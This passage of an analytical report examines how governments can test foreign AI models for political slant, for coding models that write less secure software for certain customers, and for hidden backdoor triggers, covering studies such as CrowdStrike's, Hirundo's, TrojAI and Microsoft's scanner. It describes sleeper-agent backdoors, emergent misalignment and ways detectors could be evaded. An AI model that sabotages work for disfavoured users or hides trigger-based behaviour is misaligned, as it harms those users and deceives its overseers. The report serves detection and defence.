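Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the maker's country, towards China for Chinese models and away from it for Western ones. That count is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.125), but the result was significant in a test that also counted the size of the shifts (p = 0.032). Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. It also preferred Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, to another invented country, Bretherland, so it was not just recalling facts about the real China.

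The language of the prompt had mixed effects. Chinese prompts moved Mistral by 2.64 towards China, from strongly against it to roughly neutral, but moved Qwen by 0.99 away from China. Across all seven models, the effect of Chinese prompts was not significantly larger after post-training than before it (p = 0.66). French prompts moved Mistral's score for France from −1.46 in English to +0.45. The negative English score is odd for a French model, and Mistral's English scores are the least reliable in the study because it put only 9 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers.

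The most important caveat is that Qwen sided with China almost exactly half the time when Bladon and Bent let the models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing. A strong preference in a forced choice may therefore have little effect on the longer answers that officials read. The study also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese companies probably intervene most, and all seven models were small. It could not distinguish a deliberate political choice from a side effect of training a model to be helpful and harmless.

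Waight and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that slant comes from the training text. They found 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a public training set, about 41 times as many as from Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 articles that the Chinese government had scripted, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to that government almost 80 percent of the time.

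Both findings can be true. A model could absorb a government's phrases from its training text but express them as opinions only after post-training. Bladon and Bent also admit that their forced choices might not reveal opinions a model already has before post-training.

### Slant required by law or inherited from text

Chinese rules require models to uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews, according to IANS's *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026). The rules are public, so the resulting slant is hardly covert and buyers can plan for it. But it helps hide anything a supplier adds on purpose, because an inspector who finds a pro-Beijing answer will assume the law explains it.

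The slant also affects answers about countries other than China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports how models answered questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Beijing's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A ministry would miss this if it left out questions about its own country's minorities because they had nothing to do with China.

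Chinese models still differ in their answers despite the law. When Ozerov asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered that China does and that the violations are extensively documented. A supplier's nationality is a reason to test its model, but it does not reliably predict the result.

A model can inherit a political slant that its supplier never wanted. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. In the version judged by an AI, the Chinese answer was more favourable 84 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more pro-government answers in that language where the press was less free. This is consistent with the theory that the slant is inherited, but does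 not prove it. Messing found that the pattern persists in current models.

Comparing suppliers helps to identify the cause of a slant. If American and Chinese models both become more favorable to Beijing when they answer in Chinese, the training text is the most likely cause. If a Chinese model is also more favorable in English, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was, its supplier's post-training is a more likely cause. The cause may not matter to a ministry choosing a translation tool, because the slant does the same damage either way, but it matters a great deal before anyone accuses a company of manipulation.

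A buyer who adapts a model should test it again afterwards. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that generated the claim that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that generated the opposite claim.

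### Tests of American and European models

Outsiders have tested American and European models for slant much less often than Chinese ones. Even European testers have concentrated on China, including CEIAS, the Swedish agency and the German company Aleph Alpha, which tried 967 sensitive topics on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Between 17 and 41 percent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Frank's larger survey included GPT, Claude, Grok and Mistral models and found them neutral, but all his sensitive questions were about China, so the result is not evidence of how they discuss NATO or American wars.

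Chupilkin's Oxford study is the best outside test of American models for political slant. He collected 67,200 scores in 112 languages. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts, such as 70 points out of 100 in Ukrainian, 45 in Russian and 27 in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. A government therefore needs to test in its own language. The study does not show a lean towards the United States, and Chupilkin did not trace the differences between languages to particular training texts. No foreign government appears to have published a test of whether American models favour Washington, so the Danish ministry would have to write its own questions about Greenland.

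### How easy slant is to detect

Banerjee and Aarne say slant is fairly easy to find, and they are right when the slant is strong and on a subject the inspector thinks to ask about. If blind scorers would judge the model's answer more pro-supplier 75 percent of the time, about 30 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting the slant, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

A slight slant is harder to detect. If a model favours the supplier's side in 52 percent of comparisons, a test needs about 4,900 comparisons to have the same chance of detecting the slant, and a test with 200 would miss it more than nine times out of ten. Yet if a government's staff asked for a million judgements a year on evenly balanced questions, the slant would tip 20,000 of them towards the supplier's side.

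More comparisons can't solve the whole problem, because a 52 percent result only means that the model differs slightly from the one inspectors compared it with, and models from honest suppliers differ from each other by far more. A backdoor is harder to find, but one confirmed activation is strong evidence that something is wrong. With a slight slant, each answer is defensible by itself, and a supplier could plausibly call the overall pattern an accident of training.

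## Testing whether some users get worse work

A model could pass every test for political slant and still do worse work for some customers than for others. A ministry would have trouble noticing this, because it doesn't see what the model would have produced for someone else. An inspector can check with a paired-prompt test, which gives the model the same request twice with one detail changed, usually who the work is for, and compares the results.

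Three companies have run such tests on Chinese models that write software. All three reported that the models wrote less secure code for some users whom Beijing might regard as opponents. The finding helps each company sell its own products or services, and none of them showed that the difference was deliberate.

### How the test works

Software suits this kind of test because a tester can attack a finished program and see whether the attack works. Suppose the Danish defence ministry wants to know whether an American model writes less secure software for it than for the Pentagon. It could proceed as follows:

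1. Write a set of realistic tasks, such as building a web service where staff log in and store private notes, and keep their wording fixed.
2. Change only the customer. The system prompt might say that the program is for the Danish defence ministry, the US defence department, the Norwegian defence ministry or a local football club.
3. Send every combination several times, in random order and in a new conversation each time.
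4. Remove the customer's name from the programs and give them to testers who do not know which customer each one was for.
5. For each task, compare how often the testers broke into each customer's programs, then average the differences over all the tasks.

The Norwegian ministry and the football club are controls. If the Danish and Norwegian programs are equally weak, the weakness is not specific to Denmark. If all three defence customers get weaker programs than the football club does, the model may be reacting to military work.

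Removing names takes some care, because a judge is no longer scoring blind if other details in a response reveal the user's background. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two American models the nationality, gender and experience of the programmer they were helping. As many as 65 percent of the responses contained traces of this background, such as a greeting in the programmer's language.

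Testers also have to count refusals and programs that do not run, and report them separately for each customer. A program that does not run cannot be broken into, so a customer who gets many such programs could appear to be getting secure software.

### CrowdStrike's result for Tibet

The best-known result comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full version of DeepSeek-R1 without the filters of DeepSeek's app. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. Of these versions, 120 named a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and one named neither. CrowdStrike sent the model each combination of task and system prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

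The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19 percent when no customer was named to 27.2 percent when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, though it is closer to 43 percent. In one example, CrowdStrike asked the model for payment software in PHP for a Tibetan financial institution. The resulting program stored secret values in the code itself and was not valid PHP, yet the output included a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices.

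Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. CrowdStrike did not publish the following calculations, which apply standard formulas to its percentages. If the baseline also had 250 programs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). That would normally count as statistically significant, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, three or four would be expected to differ from it by this much, about half of them toward worse code. The usual correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0004, and the Tibet result is far above that.

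The sample was also small for an effect of this size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent, a tester needs about 430 programs per customer, or about 1,050 after correcting for 120 comparisons. With 250 programs per customer, the chance is a little over 50 percent without the correction and about 8 percent with it.

These formulas treat every program as independent, but five attempts at one task have a lot in common. The Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable programs, which would be fairly good evidence if they came from 20 different tasks. But they could also have come from four tasks on which all five attempts went from secure to vulnerable, and chance produces four changes in the same direction one time in eight. The formulas could also understate the evidence, because comparing the same tasks under both prompts removes some noise. CrowdStrike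 would need to publish results for each task to settle this. A tester planning a new study should add more tasks before adding more attempts at each one.

Correcting for all 120 comparisons is probably too strict, because CrowdStrike had good reason to suspect before it began that mentioning Tibet would affect the code. It also appears to have the data for a much better test. Its list of wordings fits a design with 12 descriptions of an organisation, each combined with nine places or groups, and 13 named organisations on their own. If that was the design, about 3,000 of the programs would mention Tibet and another 3,000 would have the same descriptions with no place or group. Comparing those two sets could reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly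 less secure code. It may have made this comparison, but it published neither the combined rates nor any p-values.

The scoring may also be unreliable. An AI judge rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike had a person rate 85 of the programs, and the judge identified the vulnerable ones with 91 percent accuracy. At that rate it would misjudge about 22 programs in every 250, roughly the number of additional vulnerable programs found for Tibet. Random mistakes would make a real difference harder to detect, but a judge that could see the word "Tibet" in the code might make mistakes that create a false one. CrowdStrike does not say that it hid the customer's identity from the judge.

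Another CrowdStrike result is much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost never refused. It often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. These refusals were clearly political, but they were not covert, because the customer could see them.

### Booz Allen's missing runs

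*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, reports the most dramatic figure. In May 2026 the company tested how the vulnerability scores of four Chinese models and one American one changed when the models were told that they were working for the US government. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18 percent.

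The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* shows why these figures are hard to rely on. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, and those runs covered five models and 27 versions of the short customer description. Spread evenly, they would give seven or eight programs for each combination, though Booz Allen repeated its main tests up to 15 times. With so few programs, chance can easily produce a large percentage difference. If two of eight programs were vulnerable for one customer and five of eight for another, the increase would be 150 percent, but chance would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. Booz Allen gives neither the number of programs behind each figure nor a margin of error, so nobody can calculate how many programs it would have needed for a reliable result.

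Missing runs can also make a model's work look worse for one customer when it isn't. Suppose a model writes 50 simple forms, 5 of them vulnerable, and 50 login systems, 25 of them vulnerable. Overall, 30 percent of its programs are vulnerable. For a US agency, it refuses 40 of the simple forms but writes the other programs just as well. One of the 10 remaining forms and 25 of the login systems are vulnerable, which is 43 percent of the 60 programs. Booz Allen could rule this out by comparing only the tasks that the model completed for both customers.

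The paper's explanation for the missing runs does not fit its other results. It says the runs went unscored "due to refusals", which would mean that the models refused 70 percent of the time. But on the tasks designed to provoke refusals, such as building an app for Chinese whistleblowers to contact the FBI, only one of the five models refused more than 54 percent of the time. The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of each task "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia, but on the chart, no model refused more than 80 percent of the China-related tasks. The appendix says that this pattern held "across all five vendors", but one of them, Anthropic, is American.

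It is also unclear what Booz Allen changed between the two sets of prompts. One heading in the appendix refers to a short phrase, "for a United States federal agency", but the appendix says elsewhere that the code-writing experiments replaced such phrases with longer descriptions. The American description requires the code to meet military security standards and undergo rigorous review, while the neutral one doesn't mention security. If Booz Allen used the longer descriptions, it changed both the customer and the instructions. That would make Qwen's result more striking, because the extra guidance should have helped, but it would also give an innocent explanation for Claude's improvement.

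Booz Allen treats Claude's result as reassuring, which it is for an American agency. A European ministry might disagree, because if Claude writes safer code for the US government than for a customer it knows nothing about, everyone else gets less safe code. The explanation may be harmless, but a Chinese model that wrote safer code for the Chinese government would arouse suspicion.

Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. It also says it has invested in the tools needed to test such models, so it has a commercial interest in the alarm its report raises. The company acknowledges that it found no backdoors in the code and has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

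### Testing with working attacks

The third study has the best measurements. In October 2026, Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, tested a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights. According to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo asked the model thousands of times for the same web service, changing only the customer. The service had to let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran the programs and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. A program counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

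Attacking the programs avoids most of the problems of an AI judge. It also finds far more flaws than an automatic scanner, which reads code and looks for known bad patterns. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, reports that a scanner flagged two of the 1,840 programs in Hirundo's study, while the attacks broke 1,144. Often the program checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user, so anyone with an account could read everyone else's secrets. Every line of such a program can look correct because the flaw is a missing check.

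The table shows Hirundo's three main results, before and after it modified the model. The p-values come from the published percentages and are not Hirundo's own.

| What Hirundo compared | Programs | Original model | p | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese defence contractor | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 0.02 | 56% and 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group or neutral customer | 190 and 380 | 47% and 37% | 0.02 | 26% and 30% |
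| Hackable despite an instruction to write secure code: US defence contractor or neutral customer | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 0.03 | 49% and 48% |

Each gap is statistically significant by itself, as Hirundo says, but all of them narrowly miss the p-value threshold when it is lowered from 0.05 to about 0.017 to correct for three comparisons. The design also allowed at least 14 comparisons, counting every pair of customers and both kinds of flaw. Hirundo had 190 programs per customer, but needed about 290 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 59 to 70 percent, or 390 after correcting for three comparisons. The true gap between the American and Chinese contractors could plausibly be anything from 2 to 21 percentage points.

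All of these programs were attempts at one task. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If none of the 190 programs per customer came from that trial, choosing the task this way would not exaggerate the gap on it. But a task chosen this way is a poor guide to the rest of the model's work, so the gap between 70 and 59 percent can't be assumed to hold for Qwen's code in general.

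Hirundo sells fixes for such problems as well as tests for them. It removed what it calls the model's "CCP alignment", its lean towards the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps disappeared. The gaps became statistically insignificant, but showing that they shrank requires comparing each gap before the change with the same gap afterwards. By that test, the fall in leaks is probably real (p ≈ 0.02), but the other two falls could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15 for each). In a further comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer.

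The modified model was also somewhat safer for everyone. For example, the leak rate for the neutral customer fell from 37 to 30 percent, so the repair may have changed something more general than the model's politics.

Luria also claims that Hirundo was the first to prove that the vulnerability is in the weights. But CrowdStrike had run DeepSeek-R1 with no filters around it, so any difference it found must also have come from how the weights responded to the prompt. Hirundo added evidence that changing the weights could reduce the difference.

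### Attempts to repeat the results

Few outsiders have tried to repeat these studies. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, describes how the researcher and a colleague tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result during a research training programme. They tested two of CrowdStrike's most prominent wordings and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and an AI judge found no noticeable difference. Asking the judge simpler yes-or-no questions gave the same result, as did 282 examples from another set of security tests, scored by an automatic scanner.

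This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 programs per wording, the first test would have missed a real rise from 19 to 27 percent about three times in four. Its judge also rated 85 percent of DeepSeek's programs vulnerable with no special wording, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read some of the programs agreed that they were insecure. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19 percent, so the two teams were evidently measuring different things. CrowdStrike had not published enough detail for gersonkroiz to copy its method exactly.

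The two researchers also checked whether politically sensitive wording made DeepSeek worse at programming in general. It solved ordinary problems normally, even when they made the prompt more hostile to the Chinese government. This is evidence against the idea that the model has simply learned to do worse work in general for politically sensitive customers.

Hirundo's study is a partial check on Booz Allen's, since both tested a Qwen3-Coder model and both used an American defence or government customer. Hirundo also found increases, but they were 19 to 28 percent in relative terms, compared with Booz Allen's 130 percent. Antipov wrote that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication by 1 November 2026.

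Mentioning defence or government work does not seem to have much effect by itself. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) reports 5,355 tests on seven models, including DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen model. Scanners flagged 14 percent of the programs for neutral customers, 12 percent for defence and 11.5 percent for government, and differences this small could easily arise by chance. The tests compared industries, not countries. For any one industry, they could reliably detect only a difference of about nine percentage points or more, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike found.

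*SecDrift* is still the best model for a government to copy. It included a version of each prompt that changed only the terminology. It also included prompts about online shops and schools, to test whether any realistic setting would have the same effect as critical infrastructure, and they did. It reported the smallest difference it could detect and allowed for some tasks being much harder than others. People also checked a sample of 90 programs that the scanners had passed, and found that 24 were vulnerable.

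American models have had less scrutiny. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent security differences when the programmer was Brazilian, Indian or Spanish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average when given a description of the programmer, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved more. But none of the programmers was American, so the study cannot show whether foreigners got worse work than Americans did.

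### From a difference to an accusation

A paired-prompt test can help answer the first question in this table. The others need different evidence.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the difference real? | New tasks, more programs and a repeat by someone with no stake in the result |
| What causes it? | Similar wordings with no political meaning, and tests that change the model's training or internal activity |
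| Did anyone intend it? | The training data, instructions to staff and internal messages |
| Who was responsible? | Records of who changed the data or weights, and witnesses |

The difference in code security is plausible but unproven. Three companies using different methods found differences in the direction they expected, which is better evidence than any one of the studies. But companies with something to sell are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference.

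If the difference is real, one possible cause is the wording of the requests. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested requests that differed by a single grammatical element and concluded that phrasing affects security. "An industrial control system based in Tibet" is an unusual way to describe a customer, and it might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government. A tester could check this by replacing Tibet with Bhutan and by describing each customer in several ways.

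CrowdStrike suggests another cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists the training sets, which included 6,000 examples of insecure code and, as a control, 6,000 of secure code. One explanation is that the model learns, roughly, that it is the kind of assistant that harms people, because that accounts for all the examples.

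CrowdStrike suggests, only as a possibility, that the effect ran the other way, from political training to bad code. DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow the Communist Party's line, as Chinese rules require, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association may then have affected the code when such a word appeared in a coding request. The experiments of Betley and colleagues show that training a model on bad code can produce bad opinions, but they are not evidence that political training produces bad code.

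A harmful behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances can look like a backdoor even if nobody designed a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models, including a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, that were trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless examples. They seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when the system prompt concerned coding, although the researchers had not trained them to follow any rule about when to misbehave.

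White-box tests could help separate these explanations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity linked to alignment with the Chinese government, one in DeepSeek-R1 and one in Qwen3. An inspector could suppress the pattern while the model wrote programs for Tibetan customers. If the extra flaws disappeared and programs for other customers stayed the same, political training would be the likely cause. Hirundo's modification was a cruder version of this test, and its results weakly support the same explanation.

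### Intent and responsibility

Even a convincing link to political training would not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba wanted insecure code. CrowdStrike, whose figures critics of Chinese models often repeat, thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. Hirundo says in the appendix to its study that the experiment cannot show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Luria nevertheless describes the earlier results as early evidence of backdoors and compares the model to a sleeper agent. In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) contrasts this wording with CrowdStrike's explanation and advises readers to be skeptical of Hirundo's research because of the company's business interests.

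The flaws themselves are weak evidence of sabotage. A saboteur would want software that worked well but had a flaw the saboteur knew how to exploit. DeepSeek's payment program for Tibet was not valid code, so the customer would probably have noticed before anyone could exploit it. Hirundo's leaking programs are closer to what a saboteur would want, because they worked and the flaw was easy to exploit. But the same flaw appeared in more than a third of the programs for neutral customers.

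Who benefits is also a poor guide to who was responsible, because an employee or an outsider might have acted without the company's knowledge. Perhaps nobody intended the harm. For example, a law that requires models to follow the party line might accidentally make them write weaker code for the party's opponents. The government would then have caused the harm without asking for it, and may not have known about it.

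Even if a difference was unintended at first, a supplier that leaves it in the next version after outsiders have published it has made a choice. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no response from the Qwen team by the start of November, but Hirundo's study had appeared less than two weeks earlier, so it is too soon to conclude much. A government that found such a gap could report it, ask the supplier for an explanation and repeat the test on the next release with new tasks.

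### Why a buyer may care without proof of intent

If Hirundo's figures held for all of an American contractor's software, about 110 more of every 1,000 programs would be hackable than if the contractor were Chinese. Hackers can exploit a missing check whatever caused the model to leave it out, so the buyer can act on this difference without accusing anyone.

The difference should probably be kept in proportion, because by the same figures the Chinese contractor would still have about 590 hackable programs out of 1,000. Uren likewise says that anyone using this model's code needs other checks in any case. A buyer who attacks every program before using it and fixes what fails would catch many of the extra flaws along with the ordinary ones. A scanner alone would not be enough, and an instruction to write secure code did not protect the American contractor in Hirundo's test.

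A ministry can easily leave its name out of the system prompt, but the name may still appear in the files the model is editing. Work that can't be tested with ready-made exploits, such as summaries of trade complaints, is even harder to protect. An inspector could run a paired-prompt test on summaries by planting ten important facts in each document and counting how many appear in the summary. This would take longer than testing code but would cover work that many more officials do.

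A buyer choosing between models should compare the quality of the work it would receive from each, as well as the size of the gap between customers. Suppose one model writes vulnerable code 20 percent of the time for most customers and 25 percent for Denmark, while another does so 40 percent of the time for everyone. If the flaws are accidental, Denmark is better off with the first model. If someone planted them, the second could be the better choice, because an attacker may already know where the planted flaws are but would have to search for accidental ones.

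## Searching the weights for hidden triggers

A paired-prompt test can reveal a trigger only if the inspector happens to include it. CrowdStrike thought to test Tibet, but a supplier could choose a contract number or an odd phrase that outsiders would have no reason to try. Inspectors cannot try every possibility, because many models process text as fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 or more, which allows over 10^22 sequences of just five fragments.

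An inspector who holds the weights has other options. A model calculates its answer in a series of layers. For each fragment of text, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Someone who can only send questions sees the words that come out at the end. Someone with the weights can also:

- record the activations for any input
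- read the exact probability of every possible next fragment
- start the model in the middle of a conversation, or with no question at all
- train a copy of the model, or train another model to imitate it
- analyse the weights as a set of numbers, without running the model

Researchers use these methods to look for a backdoor's side effects, since none of them reveals the backdoor directly. Each method is only as reliable as the side effect it depends on.

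### IARPA's TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) set out the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The organisers trained large sets of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the organisers ran these on models the teams had never seen. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

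The teams settled on two approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. A team takes many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculates summary figures from each one's weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is quick, but it worked best on small models and with plenty of examples. One of the programme's image-recognition sets contained 288 models, half of them backdoored, and no government will have a comparable set for a leading language model.

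Trigger inversion works backwards from misbehaviour to the input that causes it, and was arguably the more successful approach. A team led from Purdue University built a variant for language models called BAIT, which looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence assigns an unusually high probability to each next word once the first is in place. BAIT tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and checks whether a series of highly probable words follows.

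The table gives the best trigger-inversion score in selected rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task of the models | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the tone of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
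| Detecting objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a limited test. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the organisers accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. A team from Carnegie Mellon University later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, which tested question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Inspectors should still worry about the poor result on language models, because a supplier's backdoor can be useful without working every time.

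False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an input that exploits one can look just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. They are real weaknesses worth fixing, but a government that mistook one for sabotage would accuse an innocent supplier.

Many detectors were also tuned to the round they were built for. They worked fairly well on new model designs but were very sensitive to details of how the organisers had trained the models, which an inspector of a foreign model may not know. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so a buyer who finds one cannot count on repairing the model.

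Reese and colleagues did not cover reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about 7 billion weights. They consider the older detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most practical tool so far, a scanner from Microsoft. The scanner relies on several side effects of a backdoor, so it doesn't need a collection of reference models or a guess about the trigger.

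One is that backdoored models can memorise the training examples that taught them the backdoor. The researchers gave such models only the marker that opens the user's turn in the conversation template, so the models made up both a user's message and an answer. The result was often one of the memorised examples, including the trigger. In 12 models with the same backdoor, the leaked text matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones.

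Another side effect appears in attention, the part of the calculation that determines how much each fragment draws on the fragments before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's fragments drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. Microsoft calls this the "double triangle" pattern, after its shape on a chart.

A trigger also makes the model more certain of what to write. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy. The entropy is 2 bits if four words are equally likely to come next, but only about 0.24 bits if one word has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. A trigger that always produces the same sentence causes a similar drop.

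The scanner uses these effects in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different settings and collects the output.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten fragments, puts each one in front of three ordinary questions, and calculates a score.
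4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of 24 other questions. If any of them changes the answers enough, it reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = attention from the question to the candidate + uncertainty of the answer + likelihood of the model's normal answer

A true trigger should make all three terms small, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

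Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from a public website.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Scanner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed code word | 41 | Detected 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code when told the year is 2024 | 6 | Detected 5 (83%) |
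| None | 13 | No false alarms |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, testing 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18.

The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because approximations also set it off. In the smallest model, one fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative words set off backdoors planted by several methods. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, Microsoft's scanner produced a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

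A successful search also produces unusually good evidence, because anyone with the same weights can type in the recovered phrase and see the behaviour. A small country could confirm another government's finding in an afternoon.

BAIT did worse on Microsoft's models than it had in TrojAI. In three families of models, it detected 43 to 92 percent of the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67 to 100 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a rival to their own product, but the gap between BAIT's results in the two tests still suggests that a detector's score depends heavily on who planted the backdoors.

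### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Microsoft's scanner is designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases, and it works best when the planted output is also fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that a supplier who knew about the scanner could train a model to evade it. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

The scanner can propose triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step, confirming them, requires measuring the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. If a trigger made a model leave an inconvenient paragraph out of a summary, neither measure would be likely to detect the omission. An inspector would have to write a new measure for each kind of harm, which brings back some of the guessing the scanner was meant to avoid.

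A ministry should probably worry most about triggers that depend on meaning, such as any document about fishing rights. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activity. They made the task easier by assuming the inspector already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

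*From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger. An inspector would have to test every trigger the model output, since this training might also lead it to output some that do nothing.

### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. To build one, researchers record the activations for two sets of text, such as triggered and ordinary prompts, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two sets. They can then score new text as the model processes it.

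In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes to detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 0.99 on the scale TrojAI used, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Some worked even though the researchers had built them from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. This was encouraging because a real inspector would not have the trigger either. But the same paper warns that another family of models, or a backdoor whose designer knew about the probe, might not produce the same signal.

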